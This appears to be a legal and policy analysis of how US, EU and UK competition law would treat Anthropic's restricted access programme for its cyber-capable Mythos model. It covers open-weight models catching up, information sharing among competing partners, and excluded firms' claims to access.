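In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated in July that downloadable models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. It matched each of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models of about the same skill and counted the months between their release dates. AISI warned that the estimate didn't predict how soon anyone would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview. A British and American test that month supported this caution, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 scoring 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

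The next version closed most of that gap. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, after removing hacking material from the model's training data. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model still did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), Kimi completed the attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, while on a harder version Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but they show that Kimi isn't far behind. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost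 about $42.

From November, a testing firm that no developer had approved could download a model roughly as good at attacking networks as the one Anthropic had restricted in June. The firm would have to run the model itself, and some clients might object to using a Chinese model. Competitors that are partners can also now use a newer model, Mythos 5.2. AISI thinks the gap between closed and downloadable models has stayed broadly the same. If that continues, an excluded firm won't lack any particular ability for long, but it may always be about half a year behind.

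### The exclusive period in days

Anthropic widened access to Mythos, or to its results, several times after 7 April.

| Date | Days since 7 April | What became available | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 56 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | 63 | Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with a filter on security work | The public |
| 30 June | 84 | Fable 5 again, after the US lifted its export controls | The public |
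| 21 August | 136 | Mythos 5 scans and suggested patches, but not the model itself | Claude Enterprise customers |
| 6 October | 182 | Direct use of Mythos, in three tiers | Approved organisations and, in the lowest tier, individuals |
| 8 October | 184 | Free scans by Anthropic's strongest models | Open-source projects that join |

Because of the filter, the public release on day 63 was of little use for security work. For a browser maker that only wanted to check its own code, the exclusive period effectively ended on day 136 if it had an Enterprise plan. A testing firm that needed to direct the model itself had to wait at least 182 days, and longer if its application took time. Both firms had alternatives in the meantime, because Claude Security had been available with public models since about the start of May and OpenAI was running its own access programme.

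Anthropic's critics can fairly say that it gave few organisations access during those months. It had admitted about 200 when it wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

Courts usually give little weight to market power that competitors can erode within six months. But the effects of a head start can outlast it. A company that chose CrowdStrike in May because of its access to Mythos may have signed a three-year contract. The company's old supplier could have an equally good model by November and still be unable to compete for the work until 2029. A browser maker would find it harder to argue that a rival's head start had lasting effects, because people can switch browsers in a few minutes.

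### Evidence of commercial effects

Some partners and would-be partners have treated access as commercially valuable. CrowdStrike has used it as a selling point, and organisations have lobbied Anthropic for it. But the lobbying is weak evidence of a competitive advantage, because a bank would want Mythos to protect itself whether or not its competitors had it.

In August, Anthropic announced that it was working with partners to build Mythos 5 into security products and services the partners already sell. Customers who buy these get some of the benefit of access without needing their own approval. A vendor that can't offer anything similar may lose sales, but Anthropic didn't say how many customers the products had or which vendors those customers had bought from before.

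The main public accounts don't identify any contract that a partner won, or an outsider lost, because of Mythos, and they don't report any change in prices or market shares. A plaintiff would want this evidence most. The accounts (Anthropic's progress reports, Epoch AI's review and Axios's June article on selective access) are mostly about flaws, tests and policy, so the lack of evidence in them doesn't prove that nothing happened. Lost sales would show up first in vendors' own records and in emails from clients, which a lawsuit might bring out.

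Complaints from outside the programmes, such as Simulint's and Andreessen Horowitz's, have been general. They are weaker evidence than a named firm's account of having its application refused and losing specific customers.

Share prices wouldn't reliably show how much advantage access gives. None of those three accounts links a partner's share price to its access, and a rise or fall after the April announcement would be hard to interpret. Investors who heard that AI could find thousands of flaws might have expected more demand for security products, or feared that AI would replace those products.

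A better test would compare how often excluded vendors won contracts against partners before April, between April and October, and since October. If they started losing in the spring and recovered once they could apply for Mythos, access would be the likely cause. If CrowdStrike had already been taking their customers at the same rate in 2025, access probably wasn't the cause. Even if the vendors clearly lost customers, they would still have to show that clients ended up paying more or getting worse security.

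## What participating competitors may tell each other

Anthropic expected Glasswing partners to share what they learned from Mythos, and several of them compete with each other. A Google engineer who tells a counterpart at Microsoft about a flaw in the Linux kernel helps everyone who runs Linux. But if the two go on to discuss when their next browsers will ship, their companies may be breaking the law, even though neither has promised the other anything. Lawyers call it an information exchange when competitors share information. As Singh points out, the Justice Department holds that an exchange can violate section 1 by itself, without explicit price fixing.

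### How an exchange can harm competition

Section 1 requires an agreement, but the agreement need not be about what to charge. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States asked each other what they had last charged or quoted particular customers. The company asked usually answered, expecting the same in return, but each remained free to set its own prices. The Supreme Court held that this informal understanding to exchange price information was enough of an agreement, and that it was unlawful because of its effect on the market.

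That effect depended on the structure of the industry. Eighteen companies shipped about 90% of the region's boxes, one company's box was much like another's, and customers didn't buy more boxes when they were cheaper. A seller who knew a competitor's price therefore had little reason to charge much less. Prices were falling and new firms were entering the market, but the Court thought the exchange had still limited price competition. Anthropic's price cuts for Mythos wouldn't automatically excuse an exchange of prices among the companies that resell it.

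The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), a court filing about the data company Agri Stats, explains that a company may decide not to cut its price if it expects competitors to notice and match the cut. Information about output and costs can have the same effect because it helps a company predict its competitors' prices. If companies are already colluding, an exchange also helps them catch anyone who cheats. The filing also discusses sharing efficient production methods, which is closer to what Glasswing partners might do. This helps weaker firms improve, but it can also discourage all firms from inventing better methods, since competitors will copy them quickly.

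In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), plasterboard makers had phoned each other to check customers' claims of cheaper offers. They said they needed to do this to comply with a law on price discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected that as a general excuse but said that exchanging information is not per se illegal, because it can make a market more competitive. It said courts should look mainly at the industry's structure and the nature of the information, and be most suspicious of exchanges of current prices. The Court also held that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent, which should reassure an engineer who shares a flaw report in good faith.

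A federal appeals court set out the factors more fully in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). A former Exxon employee alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had held down the pay of managers and technical staff by exchanging detailed salary data through surveys and meetings. The court let the case proceed without deciding whether she was right. It asked how old the data were, how specific they were, and whether anyone outside the group could see them. Exchanging old, public averages is fairly safe, but exchanging a competitor's current figures is much riskier when customers or employees can't see them.

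Market structure would create more antitrust risk for some Glasswing partners than for others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell most of the world's cloud computing, so an exchange among them could affect the whole market, while security software has many more sellers. Cloud services and security products also differ between companies in ways that cardboard boxes don't, so a competitor's price is a less useful guide.

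### The Agri Stats case

The Justice Department and six states applied these ideas to Agri Stats, which collected data from the largest American producers of chicken, pork and turkey. According to the department, the company took figures directly from the producers' accounting systems, audited them, and sent back reports that usually named the participating firms. Some reports came out weekly. The reports showed a producer how its price for a particular cut compared with the national average, where it ranked among its competitors, and how much more it could make by charging the average. Agri Stats refused to sell them to grocers and restaurants, which could have used them to bargain.

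The government's economist found that chicken producers were nearly twice as likely to raise prices the reports showed to be low as to cut prices the reports showed to be high. After allowing for other causes, he estimated that when producers stopped taking part, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. No court tested these estimates in the government's case, which ended in a proposed settlement on 7 May 2026 without a trial or any admission, as the law firm Duane Morris notes.

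Agri Stats agreed to stop providing sales reports and, with limited exceptions, figures for individual companies and plants. The data in its remaining reports must be at least 45 days old on average, and it must offer nearly all of those reports to buyers as well as producers. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called the result "a slap on the wrist" in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026). The judge does not appear to have entered the final judgment yet, but an interim order has required Agri Stats to comply with its terms since May.

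Private cases have also advanced. Agri Stats settled the chicken, turkey and pork cases against it by changing its practices (DTN's *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case*, 2026). In October, a judge in Illinois let some turkey buyers take claims against Tyson and another company to trial but ruled for other defendants (Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*). In November, settlements worth about $90 million and involving six turkey producers received final approval (PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements*, 2026).

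Like Agri Stats, Anthropic collects information from competing companies. But the information it is known to collect for its progress reports is mostly counts of software flaws, and it releases totals to the public. It would look more like Agri Stats if it sent partners a private weekly table ranking each company by its unpatched flaws, its spending on Mythos and its planned releases.

### The 2014 statement

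In a joint statement in April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission tried to reassure companies that "properly designed cyber threat information sharing is not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (Braverman, *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, 2014). The agencies reasoned that threat information is technical. A malicious web address or the digital fingerprint of a virus reveals little about a company's prices, output or business plans. Bill Baer, who then ran the Antitrust Division, called the point an "antitrust no-brainer", according to The National Law Review's *DOJ (Department of Justice) and FTC (Federal Trade Commission) Opine* (2014).

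The statement built on a business review letter, a document in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge proposed conduct. The Electric Power Research Institute had requested the letter in 2000 for a plan to let energy companies exchange information on cybersecurity. The department did not object, because the companies would discuss only security and not prices, purchasing or future product innovation.

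A company can't rely on the statement as a defence if a competitor sues. The law firm Venable pointed out in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) that the statement gave no liability protection or safe harbour. The agencies don't appear to have withdrawn the statement, but they have withdrawn the broader guidance that some of its principles rested on.

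### The 2015 Act

Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its antitrust exemption is in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. Private entities acting for a cybersecurity purpose don't violate antitrust law by giving each other a cyber threat indicator, a defensive measure, or help preventing, investigating or mitigating a cybersecurity threat.

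A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" such things as an attacker's reconnaissance, a method of exploiting a vulnerability, or a security vulnerability (definition reproduced in Pillsbury's *Cyber Threat Indicator*). The definition covers vulnerabilities that nobody has attacked yet, so a flaw that Mythos has just found should qualify. A working exploit should also qualify if a recipient needs it to understand the flaw. The word "necessary" limits how much surrounding material a company may include.

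A defensive measure is an action, device, procedure, technique or other measure applied to an information system to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability, such as a filter that blocks an attack. The definition excludes measures that destroy, substantially harm or break into someone else's system without consent, such as a program that wipes the attacker's computer.

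The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* and the sections printed with it state that the Act does not permit price fixing, market allocation, monopolisation or boycotting. It also does not permit exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning", so a partner's launch schedule is not exempt even if it is attached to a flaw report.

The Act protects companies that comply with it far better than the 2014 statement does. Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over compliant sharing, and the Act overrides state laws that restrict it. A company may also attach lawful conditions to what it shares, and the recipient must follow them. For example, Google could tell Microsoft about a flaw on condition that Microsoft use the report only for repairs.

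The Act also bears on Singh's complaint that partners keep information within the group. Sharing an indicator with one company gives no other company a right to similar information, so a small browser maker couldn't demand a flaw report merely because Google had sent it to Apple. But if Google and Apple agreed to withhold such reports from the browser maker to weaken it, that might be a boycott, which the Act doesn't permit.

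### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act was in force on 8 December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress acted. A spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend it again and fund the government through 19 March, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

The original Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November, but only until the end of January. On 3 February 2026 the President signed a law that renewed it until 30 September and applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the extension to 11 December. The Act therefore appears to have covered Glasswing for as long as Glasswing has existed.

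Members of both parties support a longer renewal of the cyber information-sharing law, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Democrats are due to take over the committee next year, which may end the dispute.

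Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call he hadn't seen much change in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. He also said the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, although he wanted Congress to add terms for newer threats such as distillation.

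If the Act lapses, sharing a flaw doesn't become illegal. A court would apply the rule of reason, and most flaw reports would probably pass easily. But the partner would lose the right to a prompt dismissal and might have to pay for a long lawsuit to prove that the sharing was legal. Congress restored protection retroactively in February, but a cautious lawyer can't assume it will do so after every lapse.

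### Six messages between partners

The list below ranks six messages that two competing partners might exchange, from the safest to the most dangerous. No court has ruled on messages like these in an access programme, so the ranking is an inference from the statute and the older cases.

| Message | Does the 2015 exemption apply? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in code that both companies use | Yes | Very low |
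| A method of patching flaws | Probably | Low, but higher between security vendors |
| How often the model fails | Uncertain | Usually low |
| The price paid for access | No | Moderate, but high between resellers |
| Code from an unreleased product | Only for what is needed to describe or fix a flaw | High |
| A planned launch date | No | Very high |

If Google tells Microsoft that a video library they both use has a flaw, Microsoft learns what to repair but almost nothing about Google's plans. Google's warning clearly meets the definition of a threat indicator, and the repair will also protect the library's other users.

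One bank might explain to another how it gets Mythos to write a test for every patch. The method probably counts as a defensive measure, or at least as help with mitigating a threat. Banks don't compete by selling patching methods, but CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete in security services. If those two routinely gave each other their best techniques, each would have less reason to develop new ones. Publishing the method, as Cisco did with the specification for its testing system, largely avoids this problem because excluded vendors can learn from it too.

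**The model's failure rate.** If Cisco told Broadcom that a third of Mythos's reports on Cisco's network software were false alarms, that figure might not count as a threat indicator, because it doesn't describe a vulnerability. Cisco could still argue that it helps Broadcom prevent attacks. Even without the exemption, sharing the figure looks fairly safe, since customers who share their experiences with a supplier can buy more sensibly. It would be riskier for Google to tell Anthropic how often an unreleased Gemini model failed, because Anthropic would then know how strong a competitor it was about to face.

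**The price paid for access.** Repeating Anthropic's published price is harmless, but a privately negotiated discount is cost information, which the Act doesn't protect. If two banks shared their discounts, the effect on competition would probably be negligible, because Mythos is a tiny part of a bank's costs. But it may be a large part of the cost of a security vendor's service, and a competitor who knew that cost could estimate the vendor's lowest possible bid. Amazon and Google face more risk because both resell Mythos. If they told each other what they charged particular customers, they would be doing much the same as the box makers in *Container*.

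**Code from an unreleased product.** An Apple engineer might send Google the ten lines of code that contain a flaw and ask for help. Those lines may be necessary to describe the vulnerability, in which case the Act would protect the message. If the engineer sends the whole program, Google can see features that Apple hasn't announced and start copying or countering them. Companies normally guard such code, so a court would want to know what Apple expected in return. A genuine joint development project could justify sharing more, but the companies would have to defend that sharing under the rule of reason.

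**A planned launch date.** If Apple tells Google that its next browser will come out in October, Google can relax until then or hurry to release first. Apple may hope that Google will share its own dates in return. The date is current, specific and secret, and it concerns future competition. Sharing it usually has no security value. If the two companies used such dates to agree on a delay, the exchange would also be evidence of an output restraint.

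Partners may need to discuss when they will release security patches. When several products contain the same flaw, the first patch can show attackers where to look in the others, so companies often publish their patches on the same day. They can agree on that day without revealing when a new product will launch or what else it will contain.

The risk also depends on who receives a report, because a product manager could plan a sales campaign around a flaw that a security engineer would help fix. Partners can reduce this risk by sending reports through a small security team and deleting product details before passing the reports on.

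### What partners reveal to the developer

A partner may reveal a great deal to Anthropic even if it tells competing partners nothing. When Google uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own software, the prompts may contain unpublished code and the answers may list the weaknesses. Anthropic, which competes with Google, keeps the prompts and answers for 30 days by default. OpenAI and Google could get similar information about competitors that use their security models.

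Anthropic keeps the records to catch misuse, and sending code to a supplier for analysis is very different from swapping prices with a competitor. Antitrust law would matter more if Anthropic passed one partner's information to another, as Agri Stats did, or reached an understanding with Google about how each would use what it learned. If Anthropic's engineers copied a feature they had seen in a partner's code, the partner's most obvious claims would be for breach of contract or theft of a trade secret.

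Competition authorities have dealt with similar problems in mergers. Broadcom supplied network switch chips to two competitors, Cisco and Brocade. When Broadcom bought Brocade in 2017, the Federal Trade Commission worried that it would use Cisco's confidential information to help its new subsidiary. The commission required a firewall, meaning rules and technical barriers that keep information from employees who could misuse it. Anthropic could likewise keep the people who monitor Mythos apart from those who build Claude Security and its other products.

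A retention exemption already limits how much of partners' information reaches Anthropic, but it doesn't cover products that the partners' customers use. A vendor whose scanner runs on Mythos must leave retention on, so Anthropic may also keep code belonging to the vendor's customers. Those customers might include another AI developer that never meant to show Anthropic anything.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's planned system for customer-held storage, would help more because Anthropic would have less reason to hold a competitor's code. The contract should still specify what Anthropic's staff can see after an automated warning.

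Contract terms can add protections that storage arrangements don't provide. Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 barred it from training models on business customers' content, but that doesn't stop an employee from reading a prompt and telling a colleague about it. A stronger clause would limit the records to misuse monitoring, name the teams that may open them, and require a log of each access. The programme's rules don't specify which employees may read the records, though Anthropic may restrict access in private contracts or internal policies.

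Partners can protect themselves too. Apple might scan an unreleased browser only under a retention exemption, or remove comments and code names that reveal its plans before sending the code. But Mythos may then miss a flaw that depends on the part Apple left out.

### The Justice Department's attitude in 2026

Nine days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, said his staff discussed information-sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day". He wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies breaking the law, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was open to "creative solutions" but wouldn't comment on reported cooperation among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to counter Chinese copying of their models.

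The Justice Department has been stricter about information that affects prices. In June, it and 17 states sued several large egg producers, accusing them of coordinating to manipulate egg prices (Justice Department, 2026). The Agri Stats and egg cases show that the department will pursue competitors that coordinate through data or benchmarks, but neither is much of a guide to how it would treat technical security reports.

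In announcing the Agri Stats settlement, the Justice Department quoted Assefi as saying that it is "a significant red flag" when companies share information with their closest competitors but consider it too sensitive for the wider market. This remark could cause trouble for Glasswing if a court took it literally, because security teams share information about unpatched flaws this way to avoid helping attackers. The secrecy should end once users have had time to install the patch. Assefi's warning would apply much more clearly to partners that kept hiding a useful technique from excluded vendors after it was safe to publish.

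Companies still have little official guidance on the difference between technical and commercial information. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* argues that sharing non-economic data is unlikely to cause concern and calls for the antitrust agencies to state clearly what firms may exchange. Clear guidance matters because a model's failure rate, for example, is both technical information about the model and commercial information about a competing product.

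Courts have rarely tested the 2015 exemption. A judge might have to decide whether advice on directing an AI model is a defensive measure, or how much code is necessary to describe a flaw. The hardest case would probably involve competitors who shared only genuine security information but agreed to keep it from a rival. The Act expressly permits competitors to share such information and expressly does not permit boycotts, but it contains no test for distinguishing the two.

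## How European and British competition law would treat shared access

The US antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats doesn't apply in Europe, where many Glasswing partners also do business. EU competition law covers foreign companies with customers in the EU. The European Commission, which enforces it alongside national authorities, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

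*AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) is an early account of how this law applies to cooperation on AI safety. Hua and Belfield examined fourteen proposals, including information exchange, common standards and OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor, and thought careful design could keep them lawful. They also expected cooperation that raised concerns in Europe to raise similar ones in the United States.

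That is broadly true of price fixing, but the two systems differ more on shared access. Hua and Belfield concentrated on agreements between AI companies and left aside the separate rules on dominant firms, which an excluded customer would have to rely on. Since 2021 the EU's Court of Justice has made those rules more favourable to such a customer and made it harder for competitors to defend a joint restriction as in the public interest. No European court has ruled on an access programme, so applying these cases to Mythos requires inference.

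### Agreement, object and effect

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and concerted practices that have the object or effect of restricting competition. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement.

An EU regulation automatically exempts most vertical agreements, such as Anthropic's contracts with its partners, if neither the supplier nor the buyer has more than 30% of its market. In the spring, Anthropic probably had more than 30% of any market for unfiltered models that can do advanced security work. Exceeding that limit wouldn't make the contracts illegal, but a court would have to examine them individually. The same goes for Google's contract, because the exemption doesn't normally cover a developer that competes with its supplier.

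A common plan among the partners may be easier to prove in Europe than in the United States. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the operator of an online booking system sent Lithuanian travel agencies a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it to the authorities or rebutted the presumption with other evidence. If Anthropic used its portal to ask security vendors to hold back new scanners until October, a vendor that read the message and said nothing would risk the same presumption.

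A restriction by object is one so likely to harm competition that an authority needn't prove its effects. It is the nearest European equivalent of per se illegality, although companies may still try to justify it. In 2013 the Court applied this to three Slovak banks that had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a currency dealer that competed with them. The banks argued that Akcenta was operating without a licence, but the Court said this made no difference because enforcing the law was a job for public authorities. If CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks agreed to keep a smaller vendor away from Mythos, they could expect similar treatment, even if they believed the vendor was careless.

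Glasswing's published terms don't go nearly so far. A challenger would have to show that using a model for defence and sharing best practices restricts competition by effect, which requires defining a market and comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Law Newsletter Q4 2024* (2024) reports that the Court confirmed, in a case about Kia's car warranties in Estonia, that the effects needn't have happened yet. An excluded browser maker would probably lack proof of lost sales, but it could still win in Europe if it showed that the loss was likely.

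### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if the companies prove that it meets the four conditions in Article 101(3). The table applies these conditions to an agreement between partners to pool their reports of flaws and to an agreement between leading developers to delay their models for 90 days.

| Condition | Pooled flaw reports | Joint 90-day delay |
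|---|---|---|
| It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress | Likely, if partners repair more flaws together than apart | Possible, if software makers use the time to issue repairs |
| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Users get safer software | Users get safer software, but AI customers wait and may pay more |
| Every restriction is indispensable | Reports must leave out prices and launch dates | Developers must show that separate decisions or a shorter delay wouldn't work |
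| Competition survives for a substantial part of the products | Partners still compete | Doubtful if every leading developer joins |

Unlike the American rule of reason, Article 101(3) puts the whole burden of proof on the companies once someone has shown a restriction of competition, and they must meet every condition. A joint delay that eliminated competition could not be exempted, even if it greatly improved security.

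However, security arguments fit the European conditions better than they may fit American law. Felstead worries that an American court might refuse to consider safety as a reason for competing less, whereas "technical progress" in Article 101(3) can include safer software, which buyers experience as better quality. It is harder to show that the right people benefit, because the Commission normally counts only benefits to consumers in the affected market, or to a group that largely overlaps with them. A bank that pays for an AI model and also runs Windows is both a consumer in that market and a beneficiary of safer software. A hospital that runs Windows but buys no AI also gains from a joint delay, but its gain counts for little in defending the delay.

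Companies could once ask the Commission for an exemption in advance, but it stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Partners and developers must now judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and a court may disagree years later.

### What competitors may share

In practice, European and British law differ most from US law in how they treat conversations between companies. A paper published by the OECD describes how an exchange of information can help companies collude without an express agreement. One company signals what it will do or wants others to do, and the companies come to expect the same behaviour.

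In its 2009 *T-Mobile* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a single meeting could be enough for a concerted practice. Five Dutch mobile operators had discussed cutting what they paid dealers. The Court presumed that companies which stay in the market use what they have learned. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks, it confirmed that exchanging confidential plans can be a restriction by object even without a wider cartel.

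The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) apply this reasoning to prices, output and the features of future products that matter to consumers. According to client notes such as Van Bael & Bellis (2023), the Commission greatly expanded its advice on several points, including how to distinguish ordinary exchanges from cartel-like ones. If Apple told Google when its next browser would ship and what it would include, an American court would apply the rule of reason to the exchange. A European authority might condemn it without proving any effect on the market. It might do so even if only Apple had disclosed its plans, because Google could accept them without replying.

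Flaw reports are much safer, but Europe has no equivalent of the American exemption for them. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages organisations to share information about vulnerabilities and attack techniques voluntarily, but they must still comply with competition law. Partners can pass sensitive information through a clean team (a small group kept out of commercial decisions) or an independent trustee. According to Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*, the Guidelines accept either for any kind of cooperation, not just mergers.

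### Standards and joint research

A standard will normally be lawful under the Guidelines if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A Glasswing recommendation that partners wrote among themselves would fail the first condition, though the Commission allows narrower participation in some circumstances. A recommendation that browser makers scan each release with a Mythos-class model would probably fail the last condition, because a company can't follow it without a developer's permission.

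Constantin writes that the European Commission's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. That slightly overstates the problem, because the Commission's general conditions for standards also give companies considerable reassurance. But those conditions suit openly published technical standards better than a private understanding about when to release a model.

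A separate regulation, the research block exemption, automatically exempts some joint research and development. It was adopted alongside the Guidelines (Czapracka, Harjula and colleagues, 2023, *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules*) and runs for 12 years from July 2023, according to JD Supra. At first sight, it seems to suit a group of companies that experiment with a new model.

Most of Glasswing probably falls outside the exemption for joint research. When Apple or Microsoft searches its own code with Mythos, it is using a product it bought, and using the same tool doesn't make their separate searches joint research. A project in which several partners built a common scanning system and shared the results would come closer to qualifying. But if the participants compete, their combined share of the relevant market can't exceed 25%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together would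 exceed that in cloud computing, as would Apple, Google and Microsoft in browsers. Several small vendors could qualify more easily than the launch partners, provided that all of them got full access to the results. The exemption also excludes agreements that limit output or sales, so developers couldn't use it for a joint delay.

The Commission revised another exemption, for technology licences, from 1 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Updates Antitrust Framework for Technology Transfer Agreements*. The exemption covers licences that let a company produce goods or services with someone else's technology. A vendor that builds Mythos into its scanner might argue that it has such a licence, but a partner that only sends prompts to Anthropic's servers almost certainly doesn't.

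Joint research that doesn't qualify for an exemption can still be legal, but the participants would have to show either that it doesn't restrict competition or that it meets the four conditions.

### Whether an excluded European firm could demand access

Suppose Anthropic, acting alone, refuses access to a Dutch security-testing firm that also sells a vulnerability scanner and to a small French browser maker. Article 101 doesn't help them, because there is no agreement to exclude them. They would have to use Article 102, which forbids a company from abusing a dominant position.

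Anyone accusing Anthropic of abusing a dominant position would first have to prove dominance, meaning the power to behave largely independently of competitors and customers. The Court of Justice presumes dominance when a company has held more than half the market for some time. Anthropic may have passed that mark in April if the market is defined as unfiltered models that can do advanced security work. After the weights of a comparable Chinese model became public in November, it would be hard to call Anthropic dominant even in that narrow market.

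If claimants proved that Anthropic was dominant, Anthropic would cite *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published an Austrian newspaper with less than 4% of national circulation. He wanted to use the home-delivery network of Mediaprint, whose papers had nearly half. The Court held that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable. Mediaprint's network was not indispensable, because Bronner could sell through shops or the post, even if these were worse. Nor was it enough that his paper was too small to afford its own network, because the test was whether a publisher of Mediaprint's size could build one.

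Neither applicant would pass this test. The Dutch firm can use human experts or another developer's model, and the French one can use public models to find many of its own flaws.

The *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025 gives them a better argument. Enel X, which managed more than 60% of Italy's electric vehicle charging stations, had an app called JuicePass for finding and booking them. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million. According to Van Bael & Bellis (2025), Google's main defence was that JuicePass didn't need Android Auto, because a growing number of drivers were using the app without it.

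In the Android Auto case, the EU Court of Justice held that access didn't have to be indispensable for a refusal to be abusive. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that the Court distinguished *Bronner*, where the owner had built its network for its own business, because Google had developed Android Auto so that other companies could use it. In that situation, a refusal can be abusive if access would have made the applicant's product more attractive to consumers, even if the applicant is doing well.

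Mythos fits this description in one respect, because Anthropic sells it to others at a published price. Anthropic could answer that it opened the model only to vetted defenders, so admitting everyone would change what it had built. But Google had also opened Android Auto only to certain kinds of app, at first media and messaging, and it still lost the argument about indispensability. A more promising reply is that an app connects to Android Auto to reach drivers, while an applicant for Mythos would use it to do part of its own work. The Court's reasoning concerned platforms and may not extend to every product with more than one customer.

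The Dutch firm has the stronger case, since its scanner competes with Claude Security. The French browser maker doesn't compete with Anthropic and would do better to allege discrimination, because Article 102 also forbids a dominant supplier from putting some customers at a competitive disadvantage by treating them differently. But in a 2018 case brought by MEO, a Portuguese television company that paid higher royalties than its competitor, the Court said that unequal terms break this rule only if they are capable of distorting competition. It also observed that a supplier normally has no interest in weakening a customer it doesn't compete with.

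The Commission can act quickly when an AI company loses access it already had. It opened a case in December 2025 after Meta shut competing AI assistants out of WhatsApp. In March, Meta readmitted them for a fee, which the Commission provisionally found "in effect equivalent" to the ban. The Commission has since concluded that interim measures are warranted, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. WhatsApp is a much better established platform than Mythos, and Meta withdrew access that its competitors already had, whereas neither applicant ever had access to Mythos.

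Europe's later access to Mythos proves little about either claim. All eleven launch partners that Anthropic named were American. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), although press reports in June had already listed the agency among Glasswing's new members. ENISA is a public body and doesn't compete with Microsoft or CrowdStrike. Its wait would help a European company's case only as evidence that Anthropic was slow to admit similar applicants in Europe, and US export controls would explain the delay for part of June.

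### Security as a justification

European courts have sometimes allowed a restriction on competition because it served a public purpose. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had banned its members from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that the ban limited competition but upheld it, because the bar could reasonably think the ban was necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect clients' secrets. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers suspended for doping challenged the anti-doping rules. The Court applied the same approach and asked whether the restriction was inherent in the pursuit of a legitimate aim and proportionate to it.

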